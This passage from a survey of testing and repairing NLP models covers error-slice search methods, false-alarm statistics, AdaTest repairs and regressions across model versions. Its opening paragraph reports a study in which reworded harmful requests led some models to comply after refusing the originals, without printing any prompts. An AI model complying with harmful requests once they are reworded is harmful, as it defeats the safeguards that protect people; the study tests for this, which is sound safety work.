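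When real failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with harmful requests, and both models refused more than 95% of them. A program then altered the requests in 1,836 ways, and automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to comply with an altered version after refusing the original. People read these cases and confirmed 19 (6%). In the others, the altered request no longer had the same harmful intent or the model had not really complied.

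Reading every flagged case is practical when there are 312, but not when there are hundreds of thousands. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of whether models help people get around unjust or absurd rules, brought in reviewers earlier, at the pilot stage. Two people read 100 pilot cases; one passed 83% of them and the other 84%. The researchers turned the reviewers' comments into an automatic filter and used it in generating the full set. Both reviewers then passed 98% of a sample of 200. They also checked the model that judged the answers, and agreed closely with it on whether an answer helped, deflected or refused, but found that it reported harm too often.

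## Searching a dataset automatically for groups of errors

CheckList and AdaTest both need a person to choose what to test. A program can instead search a labelled dataset, together with the model's answers, for slices with unusually many errors. This can expose weaknesses nobody suspected, but a program that examines thousands of slices will also find some that look bad by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) present JANUS, a procedure for separating real patterns from chance ones. They used it to audit Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic.

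### Combining labelled properties

The search is simplest when every example comes with a list of properties, as in a table of census records. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a program for such data. It starts with slices whose examples share one property, such as being married, and then combines properties to form smaller slices. For each slice, it compares the model's average loss with the average loss on all other examples. It reports the slice if the gap is large and a statistical test suggests that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

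Slice Finder does not subdivide a slice it has already reported, because short descriptions are easier to act on. When Chung and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, the largest slice Slice Finder reported was the 14,065 married people among about 30,000 records.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that stopping there can hide a smaller slice with far more errors. Their program considers every combination of properties and gives each slice a score:

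score = α × (error rate in the slice ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all inputs ÷ inputs in the slice − 1).

A slice's score rises with its error rate and falls as the slice gets smaller. The user sets the balance between these two parts of the score with α, a number between 0 and 1. The whole dataset always scores 0, and the program reports only slices that score higher.

Take the invented model from earlier, which is wrong on 80% of a slice of 100 inputs and on 5.75% of all 10,000. The error term is 0.80 ÷ 0.0575 − 1, or about 12.91, and the size term is 10,000 ÷ 100 − 1 = 99. Sagadeeva and Boehm set α to 0.95 in their experiments, which gives

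0.95 × 12.91 − 0.05 × 99 ≈ 7.3.

SliceLine would therefore report the slice and rank it well above a slice of 2,000 inputs with a 10% error rate, which scores about 0.5.

The result depends heavily on α. The published listing of the algorithm gives a default of 0.5, and at that setting the same slice scores about −43. In fact, no slice can score above zero when α is 0.5, because the formula then simplifies to

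½ × (all inputs ÷ inputs in the slice) × (the slice's share of all errors − 1),

and a slice cannot contain more than all of the errors. SliceLine also has a minimum size, by default 32 inputs or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. The invented slice has exactly the 100 inputs it needs, and with 99 the program would ignore it.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties, but SliceLine can skip most of them. Adding a condition to a slice can only remove inputs and errors, so SliceLine can calculate the highest score that any smaller slice inside it could reach. If that score is too low, SliceLine skips all of those smaller slices. On a dataset with 192 million rows, it searched combinations of up to six properties in under 45 minutes.

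### Clustering texts

Sentences do not have columns such as "married" by which to group them. One solution is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and look for clusters of similar embeddings. But similar examples do not necessarily share errors. When Chung and colleagues clustered their data this way, without using the model's errors, the clusters had about the same average loss as the rest of the data.

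*Domino* clusters examples by their embedding, correct label and model prediction together. In the paper's tests, this recovered rare slices better than earlier methods did. For slices in which a property was strongly correlated with the label, sorting examples by correct and predicted label sometimes worked better. Spotlight, another method of this kind, looks for regions of the embedding space where errors are concentrated.

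Both methods were first known for their use on images. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for text and a clustering method called Edisa. Edisa learns from labelled examples which clusters contain many errors, then flags new examples that fall into those clusters. Across nine datasets, a large BERT model was wrong on an average of 63% of the examples Edisa flagged, compared with 51% of those Domino flagged and 51% of those BERT was least confident about.

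Predicting errors is easier than describing what they have in common. Hua and colleagues also created datasets in which many errors shared a known feature, such as negation. On average, Edisa put 59% of these examples into its error clusters, but they made up only 19% of the examples in those clusters, so a developer reading one would have trouble seeing the common feature.

To explain clusters in real data, the benchmark uses 38 features, including sentence length, tense and the gender of people mentioned. It tests whether each feature is more common inside the cluster than outside, and accepts results that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if all 38 features were unrelated to a cluster, one or two would probably pass.

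### Why large searches produce false alarms

At the 5% level, a test gives a false alarm for about one harmless property in 20, so a program that tests 1,000 harmless properties will report about 50 of them. If the data also contains ten real bugs and the program finds them all, about five out of six reports will be false. Even eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁸), as Chung and colleagues point out.

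The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, makes the tests stricter as their number grows. For each property, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if the property were unrelated to the errors. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 1,000 properties and a 5% limit on the average share of reports that are false, a single property that stands out must have a p-value of 0.00005 or less. If ten stand out, the tenth-smallest p-value can be as high as 0.0005.

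Slice Finder uses a different correction, called alpha-investing, because the number of slices to be tested isn't known in advance. Each test uses up part of an allowance for false discoveries, and each discovery increases the allowance. Sagadeeva and Boehm considered false discoveries unlikely in SliceLine, because it usually requires large slices and people inspect the few it returns.

The problem is especially serious for text because there are so many possible word combinations. In *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns*, Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues (2023) look for word combinations that distinguish a model's errors from its correct answers. They choose among these patterns using the minimum description length principle, which keeps a pattern only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the pattern itself takes to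 write down.

Selecting the slice with the highest error rate in a dataset also exaggerates real differences. Chance has probably added a few errors to that slice, so its error rate will usually be lower in new data.

### How JANUS checks a pattern

JANUS does not search for slices itself. It starts with a list of yes-or-no properties that a person or another program has proposed, such as whether a question is long. The rule for choosing and defining these properties must be fixed before anyone looks at the errors in the audit. The procedure then has five steps:

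1. Divide the examples into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. In the discovery set, calculate the error rate for examples with each property and subtract the error rate for those without it.
3. Create decoys by taking a property's yes and no labels and shuffling them among the examples. A decoy has the same number of yes labels as the original property, but any connection with the errors is accidental.
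4. Find the smallest difference at which the estimated share of false alarms is 10% or less, and keep every property whose difference is at least that large.
5. Measure those properties again in the holdout set. Report a property only if the difference has the same direction, is at least ten percentage points, and rests on enough examples with and without the property.

For the fourth step, suppose there are 10 properties and 200 decoys, and 8 of the decoys show a difference of at least 25 points. A difference that large then occurs by chance about 4% of the time, so about 0.4 of the 10 properties should reach 25 points by chance. If 6 properties reach it, the estimated share of false alarms among them is 0.4 ÷ 6, or 6.7%, which is low enough.

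The separate holdout set matters because the properties were chosen using the discovery set. An accidental pattern in one half of the data would appear in the other only by coincidence.

### A task with a known weakness

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on a task they had deliberately made difficult in one respect. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer 160 questions, each by finding a renewal code in a document full of tables. In the easy version, one table linked the project directly to its code. In the hard version, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, and then the subsidiary's code. In one case, it returned the vendor's identifier, KAPPA-759, instead of the code, QZ-4421.

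The researchers varied four other properties. Some questions named a staff badge instead of a project, which required extra lookups. Some documents listed people with the same or similar names, had the relevant rows near the ends of the tables, or presented the tables as running text. JANUS had ten candidates to check, including five combinations of these properties.

The model answered 102 questions correctly, and JANUS confirmed six patterns. The error rates in this table cover all 160 questions, and the last two columns give the difference for each half in percentage points.

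| Property | Errors with it | Errors without it | Discovery set | Holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +67 | +48 |
| Long chain, staff badge | 72.5% | 24.2% | +55 | +42 |
| Long chain, staff badge, similar names | 70.0% | 31.4% | +44 | +34 |
| Long chain, similar names | 62.5% | 27.5% | +27 | +42 |
| Long chain, running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +27 | +30 |
| Relevant rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

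The top five rows largely describe the same weakness. The last is surprising because the model did better when the relevant rows came late, and the researchers treat this as specific to their experiment. When they repeated the analysis with 200 different random splits of the same answers, JANUS confirmed the long chain in all 200 and the late rows in 144.

A confirmed pattern can still suggest the wrong cause. In the table, questions with both long chains and running text have nearly twice the error rate of all other questions, but the others include all the easy ones with short chains. The comparison therefore doesn't show that running text makes long chains harder. The published rates imply that the model got 23 of 40 long-chain questions wrong when the tables were running text and 29 of 40 when they had normal rows, so running text went with fewer errors among these questions.

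### No confirmed patterns on two public benchmarks

The researchers also ran JANUS on two public benchmarks whose true error patterns were unknown. MuSiQue contains questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 84 of 150 correctly. LongBench v2 contains multiple-choice questions about long documents. The audit used 115 of its shorter examples, and the model got 56 right.

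None of the 7 properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 tested on LongBench v2 passed the discovery stage. These properties included question length, the number of reasoning steps and the position of the answer.

This is weak evidence that the model had no systematic errors on these benchmarks, because the samples were small. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real pattern less than 10% of the time when the property raised the error rate by 5 to 15 points. For JANUS to confirm it about 80% of the time, the difference had to be 36 or 37 points in the MuSiQue setting and 46 or 47 in the LongBench one. This audit would almost certainly have missed a bug that added 15 points to the error rate, even though a bug of that size would matter to most developers.

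JANUS can also report patterns that do not exist. The researchers shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that every pattern was accidental. JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 3.3% of these runs on the controlled task, 2.6% on MuSiQue and 8.5% on LongBench v2. When Benjamini–Hochberg replaced the decoys and the holdout check stayed the same, the rates were between 1.4% and 1.6%. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 more than halved the rate on LongBench v2.

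On the real answers, the standard Benjamini–Hochberg correction with a 10% limit selected the same six patterns on the controlled task and none on the benchmarks. The decoys are easy to understand, but the audit gives no reason to prefer them to this correction.

### Slices with 93% and 95% errors

Repantis and colleagues also ran SliceLine on the three sets of answers. On LongBench v2, it found a slice with a 93% error rate, compared with 51% overall. Its questions came with shorter documents, shared many words with those documents, and contained few names and similar phrases for their length.

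A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen by chance. Each of the three conditions splits the questions about in half, so if the conditions are unrelated, about 14 of the 115 questions meet all three. An error rate of 93% would then mean 13 wrong answers. Only about one in 1,500 random draws of 14 questions would have at least 13 wrong answers. But there are 9,120 ways to choose three properties from a list of 20 and require each to be present or absent. If all these slices contained 14 questions and were unrelated to the errors, about six would still have at least 13 wrong answers.

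One of the three conditions, a high density of names, also did badly in a separate check. In the discovery half of the data, questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the others, but in the holdout half the difference was only 5 points. The discovery result had a p-value of 0.008, which rose to 0.28 after correcting for the 34 properties tested. There may still be a real association, but it is probably much weaker than the one found in the discovery half.

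On the controlled task, SliceLine's worst slice had a 95% error rate. It contained questions with long chains, normal table rows and relevant information that was not near the end. The long chain is a real difficulty because the researchers built it into the task, but the slice does not show that the other two conditions matter. Without the table-row condition, the error rate was still 88%. If the researchers used every combination of properties equally often, as the other figures suggest, the model got 19 of 20 questions wrong with normal rows and 16 of 20 with running text. That difference of three questions is too small to attribute to the formatting.

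A pattern that appears again in new data is still only an association. Testing whether it is a cause requires counterfactual edits like those in the Errudite experiments. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model proposes patterns in the training data, each written as a short piece of code that can check any text. The program keeps the patterns that are associated with a label both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. A language model then edits examples to remove each pattern while preserving the correct answer.

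In MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. That alone does not show that a model uses the word as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns on MNLI by removing them from the text. Removal lowered BERT's probability for the associated label for nine of the patterns, and RoBERTa's for six. In sentiment data, they found associations but no evidence that the models relied on them. Their main test compares each edited text with the original and has no control edit, so rewording may account for part of the measured effects.

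### Describing what a group has in common

A clustering program returns groups of examples, but someone still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this correctly in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. They used a model that detects objects in photographs, so the results may not fully apply to text.

Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's errors. For each group, the students described a kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted the description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20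 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Among those checked, 73% of the descriptions of Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

A student's description was no more likely to be correct when the group seemed to have a clear theme. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two programs. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the programs look for errors. If a model fails on a few snowy photographs but handles hundreds of other snowy ones well, a program may collect the failures and make snow look like the problem.

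The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of these groups, they gave three different descriptions.

Counting the model's successes on a described group as well as its errors, as Errudite does, solves both problems. For descriptions that concern meaning, Yang and colleagues developed SemSlicer, a program that collects the group automatically. A developer writes a criterion in ordinary language, and a language model checks every example in the dataset against it.

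*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) also uses language models to write the descriptions. It clusters texts and picks out every cluster with an above-average error rate. GPT-3.5 describes what the texts in a cluster have in common, and a second model, Mixtral, checks the description against texts inside and outside the cluster. GPT-3.5 revises the description until it fits more than 80% of the texts inside and fewer than 20% of those outside, or until it has done five rounds.

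In a study with 24 people, those who read such descriptions correctly judged whether a new text belonged with a cluster 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw example texts instead. This shows that the descriptions identify the clusters well, but not that the clusters are bugs. Even if errors were scattered at random, many clusters would have an above-average error rate, and DISCERN would describe them just as precisely.

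Menon and Srivastava also had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 new training examples from the descriptions and retrained a small classifier on them. On tweets about Covid, the median error rate in the bad clusters fell from 72.7% to 27.8%. When GPT-3.5 worked from example texts without a description, the rate fell to 31.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the descriptions. They measured the change on the same data they had used to find the clusters. Because they had chosen clusters where the old model made many mistakes, almost any retrained model would probably have done somewhat better on them.

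### Learning a group from a few labels

A person can also guide the search by saying which errors belong together. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-5, which answered "Montreal" when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, although London is. A program might generate the hypothesis that the model associates cold places with the north, and find that it also wrongly places Paris south of Ulaanbaatar. A person then confirms that the two errors are of the same kind, and the program uses this answer to choose the next example to ask about.

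The researchers tested the idea on online comments from a toxicity dataset. The dataset already recorded which comments belonged to certain groups, such as comments that mention women or Christians, or that drew a particular reaction from readers. The program used a few of these labels to train a small classifier to recognise one group, with the internal activity of the language model Llama 3.1 as input. It then requested labels for more comments, usually those with the least certain classifications.

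The best version judged whether comments belonged to the "disagree" reaction group with 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels, 2% of the 12,504 available, but it needed careful tuning. A simpler classifier reached 81.0% with 3,500 labels on the same input, and 83.0% with 1,000 labels on a different representation of the model's activity. Groups of comments that mention women or Christians were easier to recognise and needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in them share obvious words.

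Accuracy can make such results look better than they are. If only one comment in five belonged to a group, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate while finding none of the group's comments. The experiment also used groups that people had already defined, so it shows that a program can learn to recognise a known group from few labels. A developer looking for an unknown bug would still have to notice the first few related errors.

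### What these searches miss

None of these methods can find a bug if the dataset contains no inputs that trigger it. For example, the picture model in the 2018 paraphrase study had trouble with the word "Which", but a search through questions that never begin with that word could not have revealed the problem.

Rare inputs are nearly as hard to find. If a bug affects 1% of inputs, a sample of 150, the size of the MuSiQue audit, will contain one or two such inputs on average. JANUS would exclude the property they share for lack of examples, however often the model failed on them. It excluded one property on MuSiQue because only nine questions lacked it. Edisa requires a lot of labelling, since Hua and colleagues recommend that its labelled data be at least twice as large as the data in which it will look for errors.

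The properties or embeddings also limit what a search can find. JANUS checks only the properties on its list. Clustering needs no list, but it can separate texts only by differences that the embeddings capture. When Menon and Srivastava replaced one commercial embedding model with a newer one, their retrained classifier's accuracy on a question-sorting task rose from 68.2% to 79.2%. If an embedding places "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" close to ordinary complaints about planes, the model's errors on late negation will be scattered among sentences it classifies correctly.

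## Repairing a duplicate-question detector without breaking it elsewhere

Developers usually repair a bug by fine-tuning the model, although they can give some models written corrections instead. But fine-tuning can cause new errors, as it did with restaurant slang, and a developer who checks only the examples that prompted the repair will miss them. Ribeiro and Lundberg designed AdaTest to repair models as well as test them, and they measured how each repair affected the rest of a model's behaviour.

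Their main example is a model that predicts whether two questions from the website Quora have the same meaning. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on the public Quora Question Pairs (QQP) dataset, and the resulting model labelled 91.9% of held-out pairs correctly. They then ran the CheckList tests for this task, which cover 53 topics. The model failed 22 of them, where failing means getting more than 20% of a topic's cases wrong.

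### Fine-tune, test again, repeat

The researchers chose six topics with high failure rates and repaired each in rounds:

1. Start with five examples from the topic, and use AdaTest to collect more that the model gets wrong. (A language model suggests them and a person checks them.)
2. Fine-tune the model on a mixture of these tests and the same amount of original training data.
3. Use AdaTest again to look for failures in the repaired model, including new ones.
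4. Add those failures to the tests and repeat until new ones become hard to find.

For the question model, this took an average of 2.8 rounds and about 42 tests per topic.

The original data is in the mixture because a network that trains only on new examples tends to lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, give an extreme example. They took a BERT model that answers questions about a paragraph and fine-tuned it on CheckList tests alone. The model then passed most of the tests, but the share of ordinary questions it answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some models trained this way answered with the first word of the paragraph, or with a full stop. With the original data mixed back in, the model scored 83.4%.

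The third step requires new tests because the model has already trained on the old ones. Replacing handwritten tests takes considerable work, but with AdaTest, developers can produce new tests easily enough to use the old ones for training.

### A repair that taught a new shortcut

One failed topic consists of question pairs such as "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?", which mean roughly the same and so should be labeled "duplicate". The CheckList tests also include pairs with "less" in the first question and "more" in the second, so that the model cannot pass by learning the order of the two words.

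After training on this topic, the model labelled such pairs correctly. Ribeiro and Lundberg then tested it again and found that it had started to make new mistakes. The second pair in this table is an invented example of the first kind of mistake they describe.

| First question asks how to become | Second question asks how to become | Correct label | Label after the first repair |
|---|---|---|---|
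| more patient | less irritable | duplicate | duplicate |
| more patient | more irritable | not duplicate | duplicate |
| more British | less American | not duplicate | duplicate |

Every example in the topic has the label "duplicate", so a model can label them all correctly without comparing "patient" with "irritable". It only has to detect that both questions ask about becoming more or less of something. Varying the order of "more" and "less" rules out one shortcut but not this one. The remedy was to add correctly labeled pairs like those in the second and third rows to the training data and test again.

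None of the 53 topics contains exactly these mistakes, so rerunning the CheckList tests would not have revealed them directly. But similar shortcuts caused failures in other topics, such as one that pairs "more" and "less" with the same adjective.

The researchers had the same trouble with a sentiment model. They fine-tuned it on neutral sentences about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", so that it would stop labelling them negative. The repaired model often labelled any sentence about immigration neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban", which the researchers expected it to label negative. In the next round they trained it on both neutral and negative sentences, and it learned to distinguish them.

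### Topics fixed and topics broken

To measure side effects, Ribeiro and Lundberg ran all the CheckList tests before and after each repair. They counted a topic as fixed if its failure rate fell from above 20% to below 20%, and as broken if it rose from below 20% to above it. They repeated each fine-tuning with three random seeds and counted only changes that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of topics.

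With this threshold, a topic whose failure rate rises from 1% to 19% does not count as broken, although users would notice the change. The researchers report that using other thresholds, such as 10%, did not change how the methods compared.

Repairing each topic in a single round, using 50 sentences or pairs from its CheckList template, often fixed the topic but broke others. Using up to 500 examples gave similar results. By comparison, repairs with AdaTest nearly always fixed the topics used for training, fixed several more and broke none.

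AdaTest's examples are more varied than those from a template, and that variety alone could explain the difference. To check, the researchers trained models on only the first round of AdaTest's tests. This also tended to cause new failures on other topics, so the later rounds mattered.

The next table gives each model's accuracy in percent before any repair and after repairing all six topics. PAWS contains question pairs made by scrambling words, so two questions can share almost all their words but differ in meaning. DynaSent is a harder set of sentences for sentiment models.

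| Test data | Before repair | Repaired with templates | Repaired with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question pairs, held-out (QQP) | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Question pairs, harder (PAWS) | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, held-out | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, harder (DynaSent) | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The two repaired models differ by 0.1 points on held-out question pairs but by almost 21 points on PAWS. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would see no reason to prefer one repaired model over the other, and would keep the original model, which failed on 22 topics.

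The repair lowered accuracy on held-out questions by 0.8 points. The researchers describe this loss as negligible, but they found it statistically significant. The error rate rose from 8.1% to 8.9%, about one more error for every ten the model already made, or about 320 more across the roughly 40,000 held-out pairs in QQP. Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on the questions a site receives. A site whose questions closely resemble QQP would get a slightly worse model, except on questions of the repaired kinds.

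Despite its gain on PAWS, the repaired model scores only slightly above the 50% or so expected from random guessing between two labels. It still often labels questions as duplicates when a change in word order has given them different meanings. The sentiment model lost one point on held-out data, which was not statistically significant, and gained five on DynaSent.

The researchers also tried training data from Polyjuice, an earlier program that writes altered versions of existing sentences. Training on several thousand of its question pairs, labelled by people, fixed two topics, broke one and lowered accuracy on PAWS to 37.8%. Training on AdaTest's 250 or so tests fixed 11 of the 22 topics the model had originally failed and broke none. This suggests that a few hundred examples aimed at a model's errors can do more than thousands chosen without regard to them.

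### A team that had already tried

The most practical evidence comes from a team whose model detects tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had already used CheckList to find bugs and GPT-3 to write extra training data to fix them. One member then spent about three hours repairing the model with AdaTest, which also uses GPT-3.

The first repairs caused new errors here too. The model had been missing tasks written in the passive voice, such as "The experiment will be run next week". After training on sentences like this, it also wrongly flagged "The event will be attended by the dean" as a task. The next round of testing exposed the problem, and the team member corrected it.

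Ribeiro and Lundberg collected two new datasets from sources the team had not used for training. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the tasks and most of the sentences it flags are tasks. Accuracy would be misleading because tasks are rare.

| F1 score | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's GPT-3 data | 65.6 | 66.0 |
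| With AdaTest data | 77.3 | 76.5 |

The team had learned from its first attempt before it started using AdaTest, so some of the last improvement may be due to experience. But after AdaTest exposed a series of shortcuts, the team concluded that the model had almost certainly learned similar ones from the earlier GPT-3 data.

### New errors behind a rising average

Every update can cause regressions, including one that replaces a model with a better one. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measured them by counting negative flips, the inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They divide this number by the number of all inputs. The change in accuracy is then

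change in accuracy = share newly right − share newly wrong.

When the researchers replaced the small version of BERT with the large one on QQP, accuracy rose by 0.35 points, from 90.76% to 91.11%. But the large model got 2.82% of pairs wrong that the small one had classified correctly, so it must have corrected about 3.17%. In a set of 40,000 pairs, that is roughly 1,130 new errors and 1,270 corrections, for a net gain of about 140 correct answers.

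Many of these flips may have no common cause. Retraining the small model with a different random seed made 2.32% of pairs newly wrong, nearly as many as the upgrade did.

The researchers therefore ran CheckList tests before and after the upgrade, and here the new errors did form patterns. In one test, which switches sentences about people between active and passive, the small model failed 0.1% of the cases. After the upgrade to the large model, another 90.0% of the cases were wrong. In a test that replaces words with synonyms, the small model made no errors and the large one failed 42.3% of cases. With other random seeds, the large model did even worse on average in both tests. These errors are bugs by the definition used here, and the upgrade introduced them while raising held-out accuracy.

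Xie and colleagues reduced regressions by training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities on examples that the old model got right and the new one was getting wrong. On QQP, this lowered the share of newly wrong pairs from 2.82% to 2.46%. Across ten CheckList tests and five random seeds, the average share of newly wrong cases fell from 38.2% to 20.3%. But with one seed, new failures in a paraphrase test rose from 12.5% of cases to 99.9%.

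### Regressions between recent language models

Companies that build products on a commercial language model have to move to a newer version when the vendor withdraws the old one. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied such moves between three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Because answers vary from run to run, they asked each model the same 900 questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably worse if its share of correct answers had a statistically significant drop of at least 20 percentage points.

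| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average accuracy (points) | Questions reliably worse | Questions reliably better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 5.0% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 8.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 15.0% | 9.0% |
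| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Chance cannot explain these shares. The researchers shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times, and in at least 95% of the shuffles no question met their criteria. But they deliberately chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, so an ordinary product would probably see fewer changes.

Asking each question once is a poor way to find regressions. Across all the version changes they studied, Xu and Wu picked one answer per question from each model and found 175 cases in which a right answer became a wrong one. Only 87 of these were among the 202 reliable regressions that the full data showed, so the single answers missed 115.

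The questions that got worse may have nothing in common, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's drop in instruction following came from small formatting errors. When the researchers ignored small differences in formatting, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. Someone reading the replies might never notice these errors, but a program that expects a fixed format could stop working.

Other studies have found regressions in recognisable kinds of input. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked small open models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 overall but got worse at physics, where it did worse on about three questions for every two on which it improved. Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points over Qwen 2.5 but got worse at law. In *ReCatcher* (2025), which compares models that write Python code, GPT-4o had more trouble with missing imports than the older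 GPT-3.5-turbo. An import is the line that loads a library, and a program that needs the library will not run without that line.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of open models, looking for signals that predict which correct answers an update will make wrong. In the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy on exam questions rose by 2.1 points, but 29.3% of the answers that had been right became wrong. That is about 12% of all questions, which is how Xie and colleagues count. The new model's low confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions. For harder mathematics and for code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text often helped, but no signal worked for every task and update.

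The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. This caught some regressions but also lost some of the new model's improvements. In three trials, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points. The last trial used at most 164 programming problems, so its gain amounts to about three problems.

### Training for the worst-off group

When repairing a model, one alternative to optimizing average accuracy is to train for the group of inputs on which the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this for natural language inference, where a model can learn to treat words such as "never" and "nothing" as a sign of contradiction. They divided the sentence pairs into six groups, by the correct label (one of three) and by whether such a word was present.

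Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. The researchers' method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, minimises

the highest of the groups' average losses.

If the model does badly on pairs where "never" appears without a contradiction, those pairs count most in training until another group has a higher loss.

At first this made almost no difference, with accuracy on the worst group in new data at 66.4%, compared with 65.7% after ordinary training. The BERT model was large enough to memorise nearly all its training examples, so every group's training loss was close to zero and the method had little left to improve. The researchers then stopped training early, before the model could memorise them.

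| Both models stopped early | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The worst group gained 11.7 points, and the average fell by 1.4. Someone judging by the average would reject the second model.

Group DRO requires someone to know the groups beforehand and to label every training example with its group. This is easy when a group is defined by whether an example contains the word "never", but much harder when it is defined by meaning. The method also does not protect groups that nobody has listed, which is where regressions from a repair are likely to occur.

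### Whether a repair carries over to untested behaviour

A model that passes new examples of the tests it trained on may have learned the skill being tested, or only surface patterns in the sentences. To find out which, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT first on ordinary data, then on a mixture of ordinary data and most of the CheckList tests for QQP. They then measured how often it passed the tests they had left out.

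They report a score that combines the pass rate with accuracy on QQP. Working backwards from it gives these approximate pass rates:

| Tests used to measure the model | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| All tests, before training on any of them | 63% |
| New examples of tests used in training | 97% |
| Tests left out one at a time | 70% |
| Whole classes left out, such as all negation tests | 65% |

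The model improved by about 7 points on unseen kinds of test and by about 2 on unfamiliar classes, but a developer who looked only at the second row would think it had almost no bugs left. Accuracy on QQP rose slightly, from 91.3% to 91.8%, so it did not reveal the gap either.

Training a model on one test can cause it to fail a similar one. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. The tests for these two cases use almost identical templates, so a model trained on only one of them can learn to give that test's label to every pair of that form, and will then fail the other. Labelling "more British" and "less American" as duplicates is the same kind of shortcut.

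The researchers also tried group DRO, treating each test as a group and the ordinary data as one more. With over 50 groups, it did slightly worse than plain training on the mixture when evaluated on the tests left out, and accuracy on QQP fell to 88.4%. *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022), their earlier study of hate-speech detectors, had found similar limits. Models trained on a collection of tests called HateCheck did worse both on classes of test left out of training and on ordinary data.

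Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests for now. Unlike AdaTest, however, their experiments used a fixed set of tests and did not search the repaired models for new failures. AdaTest's later rounds collect neighbouring examples that a fixed set lacks, which may be why its repairs also worked on topics outside the six used for training. But Ribeiro and Lundberg did not report separately on topics unlike those six, so their results don't show how far such a repair extends beyond the behaviour that someone thought to test.

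## Correcting a model with written statements instead of new data

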